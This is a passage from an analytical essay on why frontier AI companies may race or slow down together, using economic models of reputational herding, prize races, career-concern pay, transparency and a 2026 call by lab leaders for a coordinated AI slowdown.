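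The policy did no obvious commercial harm. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, although most customers could not use its strongest model for two months of that period. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when Fable was already on general sale.

Investors may value restraint less than customers or researchers do. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down how much the company would give up for safety. Its managers would have had little reason to do that if they expected investors to reward restraint.

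A leader known for caution also has more to lose by rushing. If Fable 5.2 had turned out to have a serious fault, critics would have quoted Amodei's essay from two months earlier. A rival who had never asked anyone to slow down would have had to explain only the fault.

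## From imitation by one firm to correlated racing across firms

An executive who copies a rival against his or her own information may lose one company money. If every company copies the same rival, the industry also loses the chance to find out that the rival was wrong.

Suppose five companies each judge whether building much faster is a good idea. Each private judgement is right 70% of the time, and the companies' errors are independent. An analyst who could see all five judgements and sided with the majority would be right about 84% of the time. In practice nobody pools the judgements, and the companies either act alone or follow whoever moves first.

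| | Each acts on its own judgement | All follow the first mover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five right | 17% | 70% |
| Some right, some wrong | 83% | 0% |
| All five wrong | 0.24% | 30% |
| Average number wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Copying makes companies' errors coincide, though it doesn't make the average company more likely to err. A company that builds too much can lease its spare data centres to rivals or sell them its chips, but if all five build too much, there is nobody to take them. The companies are also far more often right together when they copy, so copying does harm only where a joint mistake is more harmful than separate ones. That is plausible for overbuilding on borrowed money and for releasing dangerous models.

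Copying also hides what the followers know, so after a year of it outsiders still know only what the first mover thought. When the first mover is wrong, there is a 65% chance that most of the five companies hold private evidence for the right answer, and a 99% chance that at least one follower does. If the followers had acted on their own evidence, everyone could have counted the choices and corrected course a year later.

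The industry's pace therefore depends on the first mover, which may not be typical. If any of the five companies can start the race, the most optimistic one will. When racing is a mistake, each company has a 30% chance of favouring it, but the chance that at least one does is 83%. Sensible boards would allow for this and treat the boldest company's plans with some suspicion, rather than merely asking why their own company is behind.

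Even if each follower copies the first mover only half the time and otherwise acts on its own judgement, all five firms are wrong at once 5.4% of the time, 22 times as often as when each acts alone.

A joint mistake doesn't prove that anyone copied. Suppose that half the time all five companies rely on the same public forecast, which is also right 70% of the time. They would then be wrong together about 15% of the time without looking at one another's choices. Correlated racing means that firms speed up together more often than this baseline because their leaders' choices depend on one another.

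### Racing for a prize

Companies may also race because only one of them can win, as in theories of patent races. Suppose the company that wins the AI market gains $100 billion. Racing costs $15 billion and going slowly costs $5 billion. Five companies moving at the same speed each have a 20% chance of winning, and a company that goes slowly while the others race has no chance. The table gives one company's expected profit in billions of dollars.

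| | The other four race | The other four go slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This company races | 5 | 85 |
| This company goes slowly | −5 | 15 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the others do, so all five race and expect 5 each, though each would expect 15 if they all went slowly. Nobody in this example has a reputation to protect or is mistaken about anything.

From outside, this race looks much like a herd. In both, companies speed up together and respond quickly to a rival, and their leaders may sincerely wish that everyone would slow down. The two explanations differ in less common situations.

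| Situation | Race for a prize | Reputational herding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival speeds up in a market the company doesn't serve | The company has no reason to respond | The company speeds up if outsiders compare the two executives |
| More companies join | Each has a smaller chance of winning, and with these numbers a seventh would stay out | Staying out looks stranger, so still more join |
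| The company falls too far behind to win | It gives up | It keeps matching rivals, because stopping alone looks worse |
| A respected rival slows down | The others have a better chance of winning and press on | The others can slow down with less harm to their reputations |

The clearest sign of herding is a company matching a rival when no prize is at stake, but such cases are hard to find among frontier laboratories. Even laboratories that sell to different customers compete for researchers and investors. A shared danger also complicates the last row, because it can give a company its own reason to stop when a rival does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

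### Closing bad projects together

Executives who build together may also be slow to stop. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013), in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, model managers whose projects may never pay off. Every month without a payoff makes success less likely, while the running costs continue. Suppose a project has even odds of being sound at the start, and a sound one pays off after a year on average. After t years without a payoff,

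chance that the project is sound = 1 / (1 + e^t)

which is 27% after one year and 12% after two.

Only the manager knows how much the project would pay. At a running cost of $20 million a year, an owner with no reputation to protect would close it after 1.4 years if the payoff would be $100 million, and after 2.2 years if it would be $200 million. Better managers have better projects and give up later, so outsiders take an early closure as a sign of low ability. A manager with the weaker project is tempted to carry on to look like the better manager, who then has to carry on even longer to stand apart.

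Now suppose an event forces some projects to close, however able their managers, and outsiders can't tell which ones. Closing a project then reveals little about its manager's ability, so managers of weak projects close theirs too. In the paper's simulations, when the event forces 1% of projects to close, 10% close in total. When it forces 5% to close, about 22% do, and when it forces a quarter to close, almost 60% do.

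Managers who expect such an event wait for it. In the simulations, the prospect of an event that would hit 1% of projects makes them wait 20% to 40% longer. If none has arrived after about five years, a fully informed owner would already have closed every surviving project. Grenadier and colleagues call these projects the "living dead".

The event need not be bad news for the whole industry. The price of polysilicon, the main raw material in many solar panels, fell from $475 a kilogram in 2008 to less than $40 in 2011. Makers that used a lot of it gained, but the fall ruined many, such as Solyndra, whose technology relied on other materials. In AI, a much more efficient chip could make some data centres obsolete, and executives whose data centres had failed for other reasons could write them off at the same time. Grenadier and colleagues suggest that the same logic can start a boom. If good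 news makes investing worthwhile for a few able managers, and outsiders can't tell who they are, others may invest to look like them.

These events also do some good, because they end projects that managers would otherwise keep going. With the paper's parameters, the average manager does best when an event occurs about every two years.

The percentages depend on parameters chosen for illustration, and AI executives may be less protected than the managers in the model. Analysts can often work out which companies a new chip or a power shortage has hurt. If Jenter and Kanaan are right that boards dismiss more executives in an industry slump, joining a wave of write-offs protects an executive only partly. Executives can also slow a building programme gradually, without a public closure, which the model does not allow.

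### A boom that ends by itself

A boom can collapse without any such event. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), in *Herding through booms and busts*, model entrepreneurs who repeatedly choose between an old technology and a new one of unknown quality. Each starts with a private signal about its quality, and the signals share a common error, which might come from widely advertised but overly promising benchmark tests. Each period the entrepreneurs also see roughly how many others have adopted the new technology. The new technology may be good, bad, or a "false positive", a bad technology that looked good in everyone's early signals.

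A simplified version with invented figures shows why optimism rises and then collapses. Suppose the adoption figure seen each period has a 50% chance of occurring if the technology is good, 60% if it is a false positive and 10% if it is plainly bad. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs.

| Periods observed | Good | False positive | Plainly bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
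| 3 | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 18 | 25% | 75% | 0% |

At first, high adoption makes a plainly bad technology look unlikely and mostly raises confidence that the technology is good, because false positives are rare. But adoption stays slightly below what a good technology would produce, so a false positive looks more likely each period. Entrepreneurs who invest only while the technology is more likely to be good than not would all stop after the thirteenth period, without any event to prompt them.

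In the full model, adoption also rises and falls with beliefs. When almost everyone adopts, total adoption hardly depends on private beliefs, so it carries almost no information and the boom can last a long time. Once a few pessimists drop out, others learn from the total again, and the crash is quick. If entrepreneurs can't see how many others have adopted, the same mistaken signals produce no boom.

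These entrepreneurs have no careers to protect and follow others only for information. Reputational concerns would probably prolong the boom by discouraging pessimists from staying out, and so removing a warning to everyone else. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel find that a planner with only public information would encourage adoption early on and discourage it during the boom, for example with a tax that changes with opinion. The aim is to keep the adoption figures informative. A company that visibly stays out of a boom, as Apple largely has, provides some of that information without any such policy, whether or not its shareholders benefit.

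The model requires public evidence about the technology to be weak, but AI companies now publish a good deal of evidence. They report cloud revenue and signed orders every quarter, so a mistake about demand for cloud computing should show up fairly soon. A mistake about more distant goals, such as the "super-intelligence" Meta hopes to build, could last much longer. Rational investors can't be fooled often, so the model explains only occasional booms. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel fitted a larger version to the US economy and found that it could broadly reproduce the dot-com boom and bust.

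### Asset managers who buy AI

One recent model makes the career motive part of the decision to spend on AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, study asset managers who use AI to predict prices. Their systems learn from similar data and find the same opportunities, so the more institutions use AI, the sooner each opportunity disappears. An institution's gain from adopting AI is

extra trading profit − cost of AI + γ × (share of all institutions using AI − benchmark)

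The benchmark is a level of adoption typical of the institution's peers, and γ measures how much its managers suffer for departing from the industry consensus. Suppose AI brings an extra profit of 4 and costs 5, the benchmark is 50%, and γ is 10. If half the industry uses AI, the last term is zero and the institution does not adopt it. If 70% of the industry uses AI, the last term is 2 and the institution adopts it, although it expects to lose 1 on the investment.

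In the resulting equilibrium, more institutions adopt AI than is good for the market. Each institution keeps spending more, even though it makes no profit after paying for AI, because it would fall behind if it stopped upgrading. The career motive explains part of the excess adoption. The rest occurs because similar systems trading in the same direction make markets more fragile, and no institution is charged for the added fragility.

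The career term is an assumption taken from Scharfstein and Stein, so the model can't show that managers have such a motive. The term is also a little odd, because a higher benchmark lowers the reward for adopting AI, whereas a manager afraid of falling behind close peers would feel more pressure to adopt it as more of them did. The paper's empirical results come from simulations that Meng and Chen calibrated to market data, including a fall in the half-life of a typical trading signal from between five and seven years to 18 months. These results show that the model can fit the patterns, but they don't test it against other explanations.

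Only part of this applies to AI developers. The heads of asset management firms are often hired executives whom clients compare with their peers, as boards compare the heads of Microsoft or Amazon. But two funds that trade on the same prediction destroy each other's profit, whereas two laboratories with similar models can both sell them, though probably at lower prices. One fund among thousands also barely affects the share of the industry using AI. In an industry of five developers, each accounts for 20 percentage points of that share, so a single respected company could change what counts as normal.

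### Paying for results

If career concerns distort decisions, the obvious remedy is to give executives a larger stake in the outcome. Suppose refusing to match a rival would cost a chief executive $20 million in future pay, while matching it would lose the company $2 billion on average. An executive who bears 1% of the company's long-run gains and losses would be indifferent, and one who bears 2% would refuse to match. Because AI programmes are so large, a fairly small stake can outweigh a valuable reputation. But the reward has to depend on what the data centres eventually earn, because the share price until then partly reflects what investors already believe.

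Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, found that contingent pay can only partly solve the problem. In their model, able managers always know whether a project will succeed, and the others know no more than the company does. Companies can set different pay for a success, a failure and a decision not to invest, but a manager still cares what the next employer will conclude. Managers who start with a low reputation invest too much, those with an intermediate one invest too little, and only those with a high one invest as the company wants.

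Companies in the model may also have to pay managers generously after poor results, to persuade them to make sound decisions that could damage their careers. Caruana and Celentani think this may explain "golden parachutes", the large payments made to some dismissed executives. Shareholders may find such payments hard to accept after a failed data-centre programme. A binding long-term contract, signed before managers learn how able they are, could remove the distortion. But either the company or the manager would want to break it once the manager's ability became clear, and AI executives can easily leave for a rival or start a company.

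Another possibility is to pay executives according to how their company does compared with its rivals. This keeps luck that affects the whole industry, such as a general fall in demand, from affecting their pay. But it can also encourage copying. In the earlier example, a project gained 100 in a boom and lost 120 in a bust, and a follower who doubted the leader's choice thought a boom and a bust equally likely.

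| Follower's choice | Company's own result (boom / bust) | Result compared with the leader's (boom / bust) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the leader and invest | +100 / −120 | 0 / 0 |
| Refuse | 0 / 0 | −100 / +120 |

Refusing is better by 10 on average in either column. It is also the safe choice if pay depends on the company's own result. But if pay depends on how the company compares with a rival, copying is safe and refusing is a gamble, so a risk-averse executive may well copy. Executives paid this way also gain from anything that hurts a rival, which gives them less reason to share safety research or slow down together. Relative pay is more useful for decisions that rivals can't easily copy, such as how to run a company's existing data centres.

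### Showing outsiders results as well as plans

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that more openness may or may not help outsiders judge a manager, depending on whether they see what the manager did or how it turned out. Demands for more openness usually assume that it helps.

In Prat's example, half of managers are able and two states of the world are equally likely. Applied to AI, these states could be a boom and a bust. Able managers always recognise a coming boom, but if a bust is coming, they can only guess which state it will be. Other managers guess in both cases. A manager whose evidence points to a boom therefore has a 60% chance of being able, compared with 33% for one whose evidence points to a bust.

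If the employer learns only whether the manager was right, the manager follows the evidence and is right 62.5% of the time. If the employer also sees the choice, a manager who bets on a boom looks at least as able as one who bets on a bust, whether a boom or a bust follows. All managers then bet on a boom, so they are right only half the time and the employer learns nothing about who is able.

Revealing the choice does no harm if neither kind of evidence reflects much better on ability than the other. That seems doubtful in AI, since people tend to admire executives for foreseeing a boom. Prat also finds that the less likely an employer is to see results, the less it can safely reveal about choices, because only the fear of visible failure discourages conformity. Yet capex guidance shows everyone an executive's choice long before anyone can see the result.

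A little evidence comes from finance. Prat cites a 1992 finding by Lakonishok and colleagues that US pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watch pension funds' strategies closely. Other differences between the two kinds of fund could explain the gap. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) identifies another drawback, that more frequent disclosure of investments makes it easier for people with poor reputations to copy those who do their own research.

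Hiding capital spending would be a poor remedy, because investors need the figures to value a company and data centres are hard to conceal. Even in Prat's model, an employer who has promised not to look will always want to look once the decision is made. It would be more practical for companies to publish more about results, such as how much of each data centre is in use, how earlier revenue forecasts compared with actual revenue, and what faults appeared after a model's release. Executives who had doubted the boom could then point to evidence when they turned out to be right.

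### Agreeing to slow down

A joint slowdown depends on companies being able to see one another's actions, since none will trust an agreement it can't check. Some of this openness can also encourage conformity, but in a slowdown conformity would favour caution.

The clauses about rivals in laboratories' safety frameworks already let executives share the blame for haste, and a mutual commitment would let them share the blame for caution too. In the earlier example, an executive's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.13 after holding back alone and missing a boom. If every company had publicly agreed to hold back, observers could learn nothing about any one executive's judgement from the decision, and each executive's reputation would stay at 0.50.

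An agreement to slow down does less to stop companies from racing for the prize. With the earlier figures, a company that breaks a joint slowdown expects to gain $85 billion instead of $15 billion. An industry that raced only out of concern for reputation might slow down as soon as a few respected leaders did, but one that raced for a prize would need inspections and penalties, or a danger so large that no company wanted to race alone. Agreements between competitors to hold back products can also break competition law, so governments might have to approve one.

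Laboratory leaders have become more willing to discuss slowing down. Zuckerberg was defending heavy spending in September 2025, but by January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei were open to a pause if everyone joined. Amodei then called for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, in an essay published before Anthropic's November release. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed within another two hours, and Hassabis agreed that evening but said the details needed work.

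This could be herding towards caution, in which one respected leader spoke first and made it safer for the others to say the same. They also spoke during a public scare, which may have given them cover. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry a few days earlier, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress were also pressing for action. But Hassabis and Amodei had expressed similar views in January, so at least two of the four were not simply copying. Leaders who want to win a prize safely would also welcome a joint slowdown, so their statements don't show which kind of race they are in.

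Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Waiting would spare its leaders the scrutiny of public shareholders for a while. This commitment is the most concrete of the September statements, although a company might delay a share sale for many reasons.

Berkowitz noted that the leaders had not agreed on what slowing down meant, and still had to settle the pace and the form of oversight, which might include outside evaluators working inside the laboratories. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Four days after the essay appeared, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated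 AI slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry was split over the idea.

Amodei wrote that any slowdown among democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China. If that lead were six months, an agreement among American companies could delay progress by at most six months, and each Chinese advance would shorten that limit. This argument is commercial and military rather than reputational, and sharing blame among American executives does not answer it.

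The flagship models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November show that a public endorsement of caution committed nobody to a particular date.

A joint slowdown could also be a mistake, and if every company followed the first to call for one, they would again be relying on a single judgement. Outside evaluators could help if they collected each laboratory's private assessment before its leaders had seen the others'. In the five-company example, the majority of those assessments would be right 84% of the time instead of 70%. The gain would shrink if the laboratories relied on the same evidence, or if their leaders shifted their assessments towards what they expected the evaluators to believe.
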